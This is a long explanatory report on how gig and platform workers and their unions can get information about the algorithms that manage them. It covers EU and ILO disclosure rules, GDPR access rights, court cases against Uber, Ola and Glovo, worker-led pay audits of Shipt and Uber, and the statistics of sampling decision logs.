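The EU's AI Act covers both employers and platforms but requires much less disclosure. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk AI system at the workplace. It only has to tell them that the workers will be subject to the system. An email saying "From Monday, an AI system will help to allocate your tasks" would be roughly enough. The duty doesn't cover software without AI, and it has been postponed until December 2027, along with the Act's other duties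 on high-risk systems at work. Countries can make stricter rules.

In December 2025 the European Parliament, which can't introduce laws itself, asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces. The Commission had planned a broader Quality Jobs Act for the end of 2026, which could include such rules. Germany's government seems unlikely to act before it has to, since Eurofound reported in September that the government did not intend to extend the platform rules to other employers.

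### Karnataka and the ILO convention

A 2025 platform work law in the Indian state of Karnataka requires platforms to tell gig workers how to get information about automated systems that affect matters such as fares, earnings and customer feedback. Platforms owe this duty to individual workers, whereas the European laws also require companies to inform representatives.

Interviews in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* with 16 Indian gig workers suggest that giving information to individual workers may not achieve much by itself. Most of them didn't know the term "AI", and they neither understood nor trusted the systems that governed their work. They believed that people at the company were making the decisions. The report treats this as a misperception, but the workers were partly right, because staff choose many of the numbers in such systems. The sample is tiny, but it seems plausible that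 a gig worker would rather have a union read the explanation for her.

In June 2026 the International Labour Organisation (ILO) adopted the first treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Article 13 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries to make platforms inform workers and their representatives or organisations about automated systems that monitor or evaluate work or generate decisions about it. Platforms must also explain how far these systems affect working conditions and access to work.

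The treaty covers self-employed workers as well as employees. It doesn't mention AI by name, but it applies to systems that use AI, according to an ILO explainer republished by eTrade for all. Leaving out the term avoids arguments about whether a simple program counts as AI.

The treaty is much vaguer than the EU directive. It doesn't mention parameters or their relative importance, and it doesn't give representatives an expert's help or a role in evaluating the system. Workers must get the information before they start, but the treaty doesn't specify when platforms have to update it. Article 24 also requires countries to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. A platform could probably comply by providing a page or two of general description.

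De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads the treaty more hopefully. Article 14 requires "responsible use" of automated systems, consistent with fundamental rights at work. De Stefano argues that because these rights include collective bargaining, governments must promote bargaining over how the systems shape pay, shifts and discipline. A union that could bargain over these systems might obtain much more than the treaty makes platforms disclose. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and had written a draft for the unions with detailed rules on consultation and impact assessment. The adopted text is much less detailed, which suggests that employers and some governments would resist this reading.

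A union with a log of job offers could show that riders close to a bonus get fewer of them, even if nobody could explain why. De Stefano therefore goes too far in writing that a system too opaque to explain is "impossible to control, audit, or correct". But the treaty gives representatives only explanations, so the claim is nearly right under its rules.

The ILO had meant to adopt more detailed, non-binding guidance alongside the treaty but ran out of time, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). The treaty binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification. Even if two countries had ratified it on the day of the vote, it could not have taken effect before June 2027. The United States voted against the treaty and the United Kingdom abstained.

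### Do companies comply?

The directive is too new for anyone to have measured compliance with it. The clearest evidence from older laws comes from disputes, and it isn't encouraging. Foodinho, which had left its scoring system out of its 2019 notice to riders, also refused to give unions in Palermo the information covered by Italy's transparency decree. The unions went to court to get it, and in June 2023 the court ruled that the refusal was anti-union conduct.

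Disputes make compliance look worse than it is, because nobody sues a company that hands over a good description of its system. They also reveal refusals more reliably than vague or incomplete answers. The Palermo unions knew that they had received nothing, but a union that gets 30 pages on the dispatch system, with no mention of workers' progress towards bonuses, can't tell whether the company left that factor out of the description or never used it.

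The directive does at least allow heavy fines for refusal. Data protection authorities can fine a platform that breaches Article 9 up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while the maximum fine for refusing to help a union official in New South Wales is about A$78,000. But a platform that gives a false description faces no fine if nobody detects it, and under the directive a union that suspects a description is false has to persuade an authority or a court to order disclosure of the evidence.

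## What can workers obtain through data protection law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right to a copy of the data that an organisation holds about them, so a worker who doubts a company's description of its software can ask for the records. The regulation covers warehouses and offices as well as platforms, and the self-employed as well as employees. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. But these rights belong to individuals, so a union can use them only through its members.

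### What one rider can ask for

If the imaginary delivery firm suspends a rider's account for suspected fraud, she can demand a copy of her personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. This would include her trips, payments, locations and any score the firm gave her. The firm has a month to answer, or three if the request is complex, and normally can't charge for it.

Article 15 also guarantees a worker "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision, but only if software made the decision alone and it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. Her employer therefore has an incentive to say that a person made the decision.

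Article 22 allows a company to leave such decisions to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the rider, a law authorises it, or the rider explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the rider can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the outcome.

Article 20 of the GDPR, on portability, lets a worker take some of her data away in a machine-readable format. It covers data she provided, which European data protection authorities read as including what a work app recorded about her, such as her location. They exclude anything the firm inferred from that data, such as a fraud score. For platform work, the Platform Work Directive extends this right to ratings and reviews.

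Article 80 of the GDPR lets a worker authorise a non-profit body to complain to a data protection authority or go to court on their behalf. The body must have public-interest aims and be active in data protection, so some unions may not qualify. Countries can also let such bodies complain without a worker's authorisation, which would help workers who are afraid to give their names. *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, a report from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, recommends making all of Article 80 mandatory.

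### From one file to many

Workers can learn much more by combining their files. Foodinho's rescaled scores are an example. If $x$ is a rider's own figure, $a$ the lowest in the city's fleet and $b$ the highest, the rescaled figure is

$$s = \frac{5(x-a)}{b-a}$$

A rider whose file contains the original figure $x$ and the converted figure $s$ has one equation with two unknowns, the fleet's lowest figure $a$ and its highest figure $b$. Two riders in the same city can solve for both by comparing files from the same day. If one rider's 4.2 became 1 and the other's 4.6 became 3, then $a$ must be 4 and $b$ must be 5. The two riders now know the range for the whole fleet, although neither file contains anyone else's figures. A third rider can then test the formula against her own file. If her figures don't fit, the company's description is wrong or incomplete.

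Somebody has to coordinate workers' requests for their data. In Britain, drivers can sign an affidavit that lets Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, make requests and receive the answers on their behalf. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used 258 of these answers to study Uber's pay. But a union can't make requests for workers who haven't agreed, so it may never get the files of people who are afraid to sign or have no complaint.

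### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Uber runs its European business from Amsterdam, so a group of British drivers sued it there to get their data. Drivers also sued Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company with a Dutch subsidiary.

Workers had mixed results at first. In 2021, Uber told the district court that its staff had reviewed the accounts it closed for suspected fraud. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the drivers didn't contest this, and that Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore found that software had not taken the decisions alone, and refused the drivers an explanation of the algorithm. The drivers had the same problem as the union official, since they could hardly have known what went on inside Uber's review team.

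The drivers who sued Ola did better. EU Law Analysis calls the ruling the first to make an organisation explain the logic of a fully automated decision under the GDPR. Ola also had to provide anonymised passenger ratings and the information behind two profiles of each driver. But Eurofound's *Ola does not need to provide further information or data to drivers* reports that the court found the request for all personal data too general and let Ola keep the data format it had used.

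On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in favour of drivers in cases against Uber and Ola. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, six drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud or other harmful activities asked how it matched drivers with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated average ratings. The court ordered Uber to explain its matching and pricing. In the Ola case, WageIndicator reports, drivers asked about trip allocation, an "earning profile" and a "fraud probability score". The court ordered Ola to explain how it used the profile and the score.

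The third judgment concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its systems flagged them for fraud. Three of the drivers won. According to Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Uber had not given them a hearing and could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software. Uber's unchallenged statement had been enough in 2021, but now it had to prove that a human had made a difference to the decision. This is a much better rule for people who can't see how the company makes decisions.

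In October 2023 a court found that Uber had disobeyed the April ruling in the cases of two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) puts the penalty at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. Uber's revenue that year was roughly $100 million a day. Uber maintained that trained staff had reviewed the accounts.

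Regulators can impose larger penalties. In January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million, partly for making access requests unnecessarily difficult. More than 170 French drivers had complained through a human rights organisation. Ola closed its British business a few months later, so any explanation of its software was then of little use to drivers there.

### What counts as an explanation

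The Amsterdam court left open how detailed an explanation must be in other cases. The Court of Justice of the EU gave a fuller answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

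The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. The company must explain even a complicated process. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because few people could use either to contest a decision. The Court suggested telling the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

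For the suspended rider, suppose the firm calculates a fraud score as

$$F = 0.1c + 0.05m$$

where $c$ is the number of orders she cancelled that week and $m$ the number she marked as delivered while away from the customer's address. It suspends anyone who scores above 0.8. She had five cancellations and seven such deliveries, so she scored 0.85. (The formula is invented.) Sending her the formula would not satisfy the Court. Telling her that with four cancellations she would have scored 0.75 and kept her account probably would, if the firm also explained which data it had used. She could then reply that one of the five restaurants had been closed.

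Her union would rather have the formula, because an explanation that works well for one layperson can be of little use to a union. An analyst could use the formula to work out which other riders were close to suspension, or compare it with next year's version. The judgment doesn't stop a company from supplying both, but the official guidelines the Court cites say that companies don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

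The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible but false explanation breaks the law, but such an explanation is hard to detect. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year, to check the explanation. The EU Court did not require that list. It held that CK could check the accuracy of her own data, and that the company had to explain why the real result differed from the one it gave her. She knew about the difference only because the company had praised her credit after the operator had turned her down. A rider given a false explanation that was consistent with the decision would have no such discrepancy to reveal it.

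The judgment applies only to decisions that software makes alone, but the Court interprets that category fairly broadly. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that calculating a score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A delivery firm whose manager approves nearly every suspension the software recommends may therefore owe riders an explanation.

### When the company pleads a trade secret

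Dun & Bradstreet argued that a fuller answer would expose a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The EU Court held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance with such a rule. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the answer contains other people's data.

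This is a sensible compromise, since the company no longer decides for itself what counts as secret. It could also help outside Austria. Italy's transparency decree exempts systems protected by commercial secrecy, but that exemption can't automatically block an Italian rider's request under the GDPR. According to Eurofound, the Amsterdam appeal court had already refused to let trade secrets prevent disclosure of information needed to explain an algorithmic decision.

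A union might still learn very little, because the authority could read the secret material, find the explanation adequate and release nothing more. The authority may also have no one who can tell whether a formula on paper matches the one in the software. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets a court restrict secret documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. A court dealing with an access request might do something similar and admit an analyst chosen by the union.

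### Changes in Brussels and London

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the right of access as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The change would let companies refuse a request, or charge for it, if someone was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. At present the purpose doesn't matter. The EU Court held in 2023 that a patient could demand a free copy of dental records to sue the dentist. The Amsterdam district court had already rejected Uber and Ola's claims that the drivers were abusing the right.

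Ponce Del Castillo and Le Bonniec, writing for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the Commission's amendments to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. Turki reports that they concluded workers would have found it harder to win. The drivers wanted their data partly for a dispute about work, so the companies would clearly have had a better argument under the amendments. However, nobody can know how a judge would have ruled, and the institute is on the unions' side.

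Employers also have a real grievance, because a departing manager can demand every email that mentions her mainly to make a settlement cheaper than the search. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed a clearer rule on abusive requests but wanted it to depend on abusive intent. That would cover someone who offers to withdraw a request in exchange for money, but not a rider who wants to know why she lost her job.

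The Commission also proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, points out that a company could then treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under that rule, Uber could have argued that it needed automated fraud detection to carry out its contracts with drivers. An early draft from the Council, which represents EU governments, appears to have dropped the proposed changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

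The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027. The two must then negotiate a final text, so the existing rules still apply. A union considering a mass request has good reason to make it soon.

Britain has already changed its law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Companies can now leave most significant decisions to software without a contract, consent or a law that specifically authorises them. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Companies must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely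 automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", a test close to the one Uber failed in Amsterdam.

The Act also confirms that an employer answering an access request only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. The employer can pause the deadline while it waits for necessary clarification. If the dispute reaches court, the judge can inspect the withheld material before deciding whether the worker may have it. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

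### What a request can't reach

Workers who obtain their data may not be able to understand it. Binns and colleagues found that Uber typically sent a driver 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its systems. The tables had no trip number to link them, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by time. They could not use a year of passengers' fares because a field that had held the fare apparently began to hold something else. The researchers checked the meaning of some fields with drivers and built a tool so that Worker Info Exchange's staff could process the files without technical skills, but few unions have a university team to do this for them.

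Workers also can't obtain their colleagues' data under data protection law. A rider who thinks the dispatcher offers her fewer orders than it offers other riders needs to see their offers, and her own file doesn't show them. If 60 riders out of 1,000 pool their files, they can compare themselves with each other but not with the other 940, some of whom the firm may be favouring.

Even a good answer can come too late to be useful. If the delivery firm raised its punctuality offset on 14 March and a rider asked for her data on 1 April, the firm might not have to reply until July. A refusal could take years to overturn. CK won her case in an Austrian court in October 2019, but the EU Court did not explain what that ruling entitled her to until more than five years later.

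The reply would probably not include the offset, because it isn't data about any particular rider. The offset might count as part of the logic of an automated decision, but the firm could say that the dispatcher balances punctuality against distance without giving the number. Pooled trip records would be more useful if they showed that the app began allowing less time for the same journeys in mid-March.

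Workers also can't use the GDPR to test the software themselves. The closest they get is the Court's suggestion that a company say how different data would have changed the result. To answer honestly, the delivery firm has to rerun the fraud check that suspended the rider, with four cancellations instead of five. But the firm runs the test and reports the result, so the rider can't choose another input, watch the software run or confirm that the firm used the same version.

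## What have workers found out with the data they obtained?

Workers who pooled their records have mostly found out about pay, because their apps or files record the payments they received but not the offers they never got. They can tell when an hour's work brings in less than it used to without understanding how the algorithm works. They have had much more trouble finding out what the company changed.

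### Shipt's old formula

Shipt, an American grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its workers $5 an order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it moved them to a new algorithm that it said rewarded effort, but it didn't publish the formula. Many workers suspected a pay cut. They began sending screenshots of their pay history to organisers, who typed the figures into a spreadsheet.

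Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, then built the Shipt Calculator, a program that reads screenshots sent by text message. Calacci and Pentland (2022) used it to analyse 5,271 orders from 140 workers. Because the old formula was public, they could calculate what each order would have paid under it. One worker received $14.00 for an order worth $187.55. The old pay would have been

$$5 + 0.075 \times 187.55 \approx \$19.07$$

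so the change cost that worker about $5.

Shipt had said that average base pay would "remain consistent overall" under its new algorithm. This was roughly true, as workers received an average of 57 cents more per order. But 42% of them earned less than they would have under the old formula, and half of those lost at least 10%.

The same workers lost pay week after week. The non-profit Coworker.org, which helped to organise the project, argued in *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020) that random errors in Shipt's estimates of effort would have affected all workers equally. This is a fair argument against random error, but it doesn't show that Shipt treated anyone unfairly, because a worker who usually delivers small, expensive orders would lose pay every week even under a formula that measured effort perfectly. To tell these explanations apart, the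 researchers needed the number of items and the distance driven for each order, which their data didn't include.

Shipt workers called a three-day stoppage that October to demand the old formula back. According to Gizmodo's *Shipt’s ‘Effort-Based’ Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*, Shipt replied that the new model better accounted for driving times, busy periods and the number of products. Workers could also see a pay range before accepting an order, but they still couldn't check whether the software calculated effort as Shipt described.

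### 258 Uber drivers

Uber's British drivers also used to be paid by a formula they could follow. The fare depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the UK by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on the place, the time, the chance that someone cancels and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

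Binns and colleagues compared records from before and after the change for 258 drivers, who had made more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers spent two years on the project, often working in the offices of Worker Info Exchange, which had made the access requests. They decided what to measure partly through a session with fifteen drivers.

The drivers cared a good deal about what counts as working time. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available for work. If $P$ is a week's pay, $D$ the hours spent driving to and with passengers, and $W$ the hours spent waiting, then

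$$\text{Uber's hourly pay} = \frac{P}{D}, \qquad \text{the tribunal's hourly pay} = \frac{P}{D+W}$$

Between 2020 and 2024, drivers averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before paying for fuel, insurance and repairs. Drivers at the session called the lower line on the graph "the real line".

After adjusting for inflation, the researchers found that hourly pay by the tribunal's definition fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, a drop of 14%. By Uber's definition it fell from £37.01 to £35.91, or 3%. Dividing the first measure by the second shows that Uber paid for about 60% of logged-in time before the change and 53% after. Longer waits therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the fall in real hourly pay by the tribunal's definition, and lower pay for driving accounts for the rest. In most months since 2023,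 drivers had spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

Recruitment, rather than the pricing software, may have caused the longer waits. Drivers at the session blamed recruitment, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road. If they were right, Uber could have reduced hourly pay just by signing up more drivers, since a waiting driver costs it almost nothing. An inspector who examined only the pricing algorithm would miss the effect of recruitment on pay.

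Pay also became more unequal. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers say this drop is larger than the one across all drivers, which makes sense only if they didn't adjust these two figures for inflation. This comparison is probably their best because it follows the same people. The average for all drivers also includes newcomers, who earned more.

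### How Uber's share rose and stayed the same

The University of Oxford (2025) announced that Uber's commission had risen from around 25% to 29%. According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber replied that its average share had "remained stable". Both statements are consistent with the study, because 29% is the median and the mean was still 25%. The mean was lower because on some trips Uber took very little or even paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

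Averaging Uber's percentage share across trips can also understate its share of total fares. For example, if Uber kept 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share would be 25%, but it would have kept £17 out of £50, or 34%. The study found that Uber did take a larger share of more expensive trips, sometimes over half, and that drivers earned less per minute on them. The amount Uber kept after paying drivers rose from £8.47 per hour of driving between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. If those figures aren't adjusted for inflation, rising prices explain part of the increase.

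Uber began showing drivers its average weekly share in the app around the end of 2024. Its figure is lower than the researchers' would be because Uber subtracts passengers' discounts and the fees it pays to third parties. A weekly average also can't show drivers that they do worst on expensive trips.

The evidence that pay became harder to predict is weaker. The researchers trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it, such as distance and time of day. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative scores are worse. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. The researchers concluded that dynamic pricing had made drivers' old knowledge of which trips pay well much less useful.

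But a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. If Uber had abandoned its old pay patterns, these models should have failed too. The collapse may be due as much to the models, or to changes in what Uber's files recorded, as to Uber's pricing. A model trained on 2023 trips also did well on 2024 trips, so drivers could presumably learn the new patterns within a year or so.

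The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, and the 258 in the study had all signed up with a group that campaigns against it, so they may have had more complaints than most. Uber introduced the new system across the country within months, which left no drivers on the old one for comparison. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing at the time. Binns and colleagues therefore don't claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay or the longer waits. They have stronger evidence that it caused the variation in Uber's share, because that share was fixed under the old system.

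Uber called some of the claims "totally false" and said it didn't recognise the figures. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber also said that UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before. That total would rise if more people drove for longer, so it is consistent with a fall in hourly pay. The researchers published their code and data, and Uber has the records of all its drivers, so it could identify any errors in their work.

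Worker Info Exchange went further than the study it had just helped to produce. TaxiPoint reports that the group estimated UK drivers' losses at $1.6 billion in a year, based on a rise in Uber's global commission from 20% to 30%. But the study found that Uber's mean share in the UK had stayed at 25%.

### Newcastle and Amsterdam, 2026

Worker Info Exchange published a smaller audit of Newcastle in 2026, using the records of 23 Uber drivers who had made more than 420,000 trips. TaxiPoint reports that Uber's average share rose from 25.2% in 2024 to 30.1% in 2025, while drivers' real earnings fell by 6.4%. The sample is very small and covers only one city. But both years came after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, so if the figures hold up, Uber's share was still changing long after the switch, without any announcement of a new system.

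In September 2026 the group's international arm filed a collective claim against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court. It had sent a formal warning the previous November, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). It argues that dynamic pay and the allocation of trips are automated decisions that break Article 22 of the GDPR. The claim covers about 241,000 drivers and seeks compensation and an order to stop these practices.

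The economics consultancy Oxera estimated for the claimants that dynamic pay had cost affected UK drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and Dutch drivers €7,500 a year since 2022, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. These estimates depend on what Oxera assumed drivers would have earned without dynamic pay.

Drivers fear that the software learns the lowest pay each of them will accept. According to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, Uber says it doesn't base the price of a trip on an individual driver's behaviour or use a driver's history of accepting and rejecting trips to personalise pay. But Binns and colleagues point out that Uber's chief executive had told investors that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Records of completed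 trips can't settle whether Uber personalises pay, because they don't show what it would have offered another driver for the same trip.

The month before the claim, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for closing drivers' accounts through automated systems without adequate notice. Uber said it would appeal. The authority had previously fined Uber €10 million in January 2024.

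### What drivers in Colorado expected

A drivers' union in Colorado wanted data to help it win a transparency law, after failing to get a bill through the state legislature in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists because the lobbyists could quote internal figures. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool the researchers built with the union before its next attempt.

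The drivers suspected that platforms deliberately stop people from reaching their bonuses, much like the gig workers in India who said orders slowed down near the threshold. To test this, the drivers would have had to take a screenshot of every offer in the 15 to 30 seconds before it vanished, often while driving. The union and the researchers chose instead to measure Uber's share of the fare, which was easier. The drivers never found out whether their suspicion was right.

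The researchers first suggested putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report what they had paid. Drivers pointed out that a passenger might complain and Uber might then close the driver's account. The team instead used Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves a driver's whole work history once the driver logs in. One researcher checked Argyle's figures by booking rides from another researcher, who also drives for Uber.

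Forty-five drivers contributed data on 76,625 trips, on which Uber's average share was 30%. That figure is probably somewhat too high because the researchers removed trips on which Uber lost money. The share peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024.

Before seeing their own results, the drivers guessed that Uber took 55%. The true figure for those who answered was 33%, and they thought 21% would be fair. Their overestimate is understandable, because the average passenger paid $24.71 and the driver got $13.60 before tips, a difference of 45%. Uber's fee was only $7.44, or 30% of what the passenger paid, and the rest of the difference presumably went on taxes and other charges.

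The average didn't help the union much in public, and the organisers preferred extreme cases, such as trips on which Uber had kept 80% or more. Calacci and colleagues write that when the figures didn't support the organisers' arguments, they looked for other data that would. This is normal in politics, but it gives an employer reasonable grounds to ask for all the data behind a union's findings, including the results the union didn't publicise.

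Colorado passed a law in June 2024 that has, since February 2025, required ride-hailing companies to show drivers on a single screen, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The union had needed FairFare to collect this information. The law doesn't limit the company's share. Organisers told the researchers that the data had influenced the bill's wording, but the researchers couldn't trace any phrase to the data, and the journal version of *FairFare* mentions only an influence on "state-level advocacy".

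### Inside the Glovo app

In Italy, researchers examined the software on riders' phones. The data protection authority, the Garante, had already fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, in 2021 over its undisclosed rider scores. Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021) records that the Garante also ordered the company to check its shift-booking and order-assignment algorithms for discrimination.

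Claudio Agosti and Gaetano Priori of Tracking Exposed, now reversing.works, concluded that Glovo's app for riders was passing their locations to outside companies, including Google, even after working hours, and that Glovo appeared to have a hidden score for its riders. They took the app apart to see how it worked and studied the data it sent out. The group's slides, *Reverse engineering per le masse*, trace the investigation to a rider who had lost his Glovo account. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* describes four years of research.

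The Garante opened its second case after news reports about the rider who died in Florence in 2022 and whose account the company then closed. It also looked into the researchers' findings. According to ID Tech Wire, the Garante's inspectors confirmed that Foodinho had shared the locations of off-duty riders as recently as August 2023.

The researchers had much stronger evidence about the locations than about the score. Anyone who can read a phone's traffic can see that it contains coordinates and where they are being sent, but the inspectors had to query the company's live system to check what the app's score was.

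The company may not have known about all of the location sharing. In EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, the investigators suggest that it had probably never analysed its own app's traffic until the authority asked. If so, a manager might have given a wrong answer in good faith when a union official asked whether the app tracked riders at home.

In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million and banned it from using facial recognition to check riders' identities. According to Eurofound (2024), Foodinho also had to show riders an icon when location tracking was on, turn tracking off when the app was in the background, and prevent discriminatory use of ratings based on customer feedback. The authority had told the company to check its algorithms for discrimination three years earlier. When inspectors returned before the fine, customer ratings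 still made up a third of the score that decided which riders in Florence could book shifts first.

### Who did the work

Researchers with technical training did the analysis in all these investigations, except perhaps in Newcastle, where Worker Info Exchange had years of practice. When Calacci and Pentland published their paper, no workers' group had used the Shipt Calculator without a researcher's help. The Colorado union received its results as slides with explanations. Binns and colleagues analysed the Uber drivers' pooled records themselves. They warn other researchers that getting companies to answer requests often takes a lawyer and complaints to regulators.

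Some tools are easier to use because users don't have to work out how an algorithm behaves. *FareShare*, which also relies on Argyle, estimates how much a driver lost while suspended, which gives union staff the figure they need for a claim. A drivers' union began a three-month trial of it in December 2024.

Workers also helped shape the research. If the Colorado drivers had not objected, the researchers would have put codes in cars, and some drivers might have lost their jobs as a result. Uber drivers suggested measuring waiting time, which accounted for most of the fall in their hourly pay. A union official could contribute in the same way without knowing how to program.

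Better software doesn't solve the problem of getting enough people to take part. *Forced volatility* (2026) describes a WhatsApp bot that collects pay screenshots from couriers for Blinkit, an Indian company that delivers groceries within minutes. The bot worked in Hindi and asked for a screenshot every Monday, when Blinkit sent couriers their pay figures. Few couriers replied, so the researchers programmed the bot to remind them every day.

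## What can a non-expert inspector establish about a system's behaviour?

A union official without a university team behind her can still find out a good deal about an algorithmic system, but how much depends on what she is trying to show. At the imaginary delivery firm, she might want to check any of these claims:

- A rule or target exists, such as a punctuality offset of five percentage points.
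- The firm applied a rule to a particular rider.
- Something never happens, such as a suspension that nobody reviewed.
- Outcomes differ between groups, such as the rates at which women and men get job offers.
- One factor, such as a rider's distance from her bonus, causes a difference.

A non-expert inspector could settle some questions about a system's behaviour with a screenshot, while others require thousands of records or an engineer. All the answers depend on the records being genuine, which the inspector has to check separately.

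### One screenshot, one rider

A non-expert can prove that a rule exists from a single record. If the settings page shows an offset of five, an official needs no training to read it. Failing to find a rule is much weaker evidence that none exists. A manager who searches the settings for "bonus" and finds nothing may have missed a rule with another name, or one that a programmer wrote into the code.

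The system may also use a different number from the one on the page, because a city's own setting might override the national one. The official can check this by asking for a logged decision that used the number. She also needs a logged decision to show that the firm applied a rule to a particular person.

A non-expert inspector who has the formula and the worker's figures can check a simple rule, such as a fraud score that got a rider suspended, by redoing the calculation on a phone. She also needs the time of the decision, the version of the rule and a note of what any reviewer did. If the firm stored only the word "suspended", nobody can tell whether the score or a manager was responsible. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) recommends that organisations keep records at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its decisions, so that others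 can review the whole process.

It is much harder to trace why a rider wasn't offered an order than why a rider was suspended, because the offer may have depended on where 40 other people were. An official who wants to know why one rider got no offer at 8:14 pm needs someone to run the software.

### Why a sample can't prove "never"

Suppose the firm tells the official that a staff member reviews every suspension before it takes effect. One unreviewed suspension would prove this false. She draws 300 records at random from last year's 20,000 suspensions, and all of them show a review.

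If a share $p$ of all suspensions had no review, the chance of drawing 300 reviewed ones would be $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

She can therefore rule out a rate above about 1% with the usual 95% confidence. A 1% rate would still mean 200 unreviewed suspensions a year, though the true number may well be zero. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, because the upper limit after $n$ checks without a failure is roughly $3/n$.

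Reading 3,000 records would bring the limit down to about 20 suspensions. If only one of the 20,000 suspensions had gone unreviewed, she would have to read 19,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding it.

An inspector checking whether a person reviewed each suspension may not need a sample if the log has a field for the reviewer's name, since someone at the firm can list every suspension where that field is empty. Reading a sample is more useful for judging whether the reviews were real, because a named reviewer could have approved 40 suspensions in two minutes.

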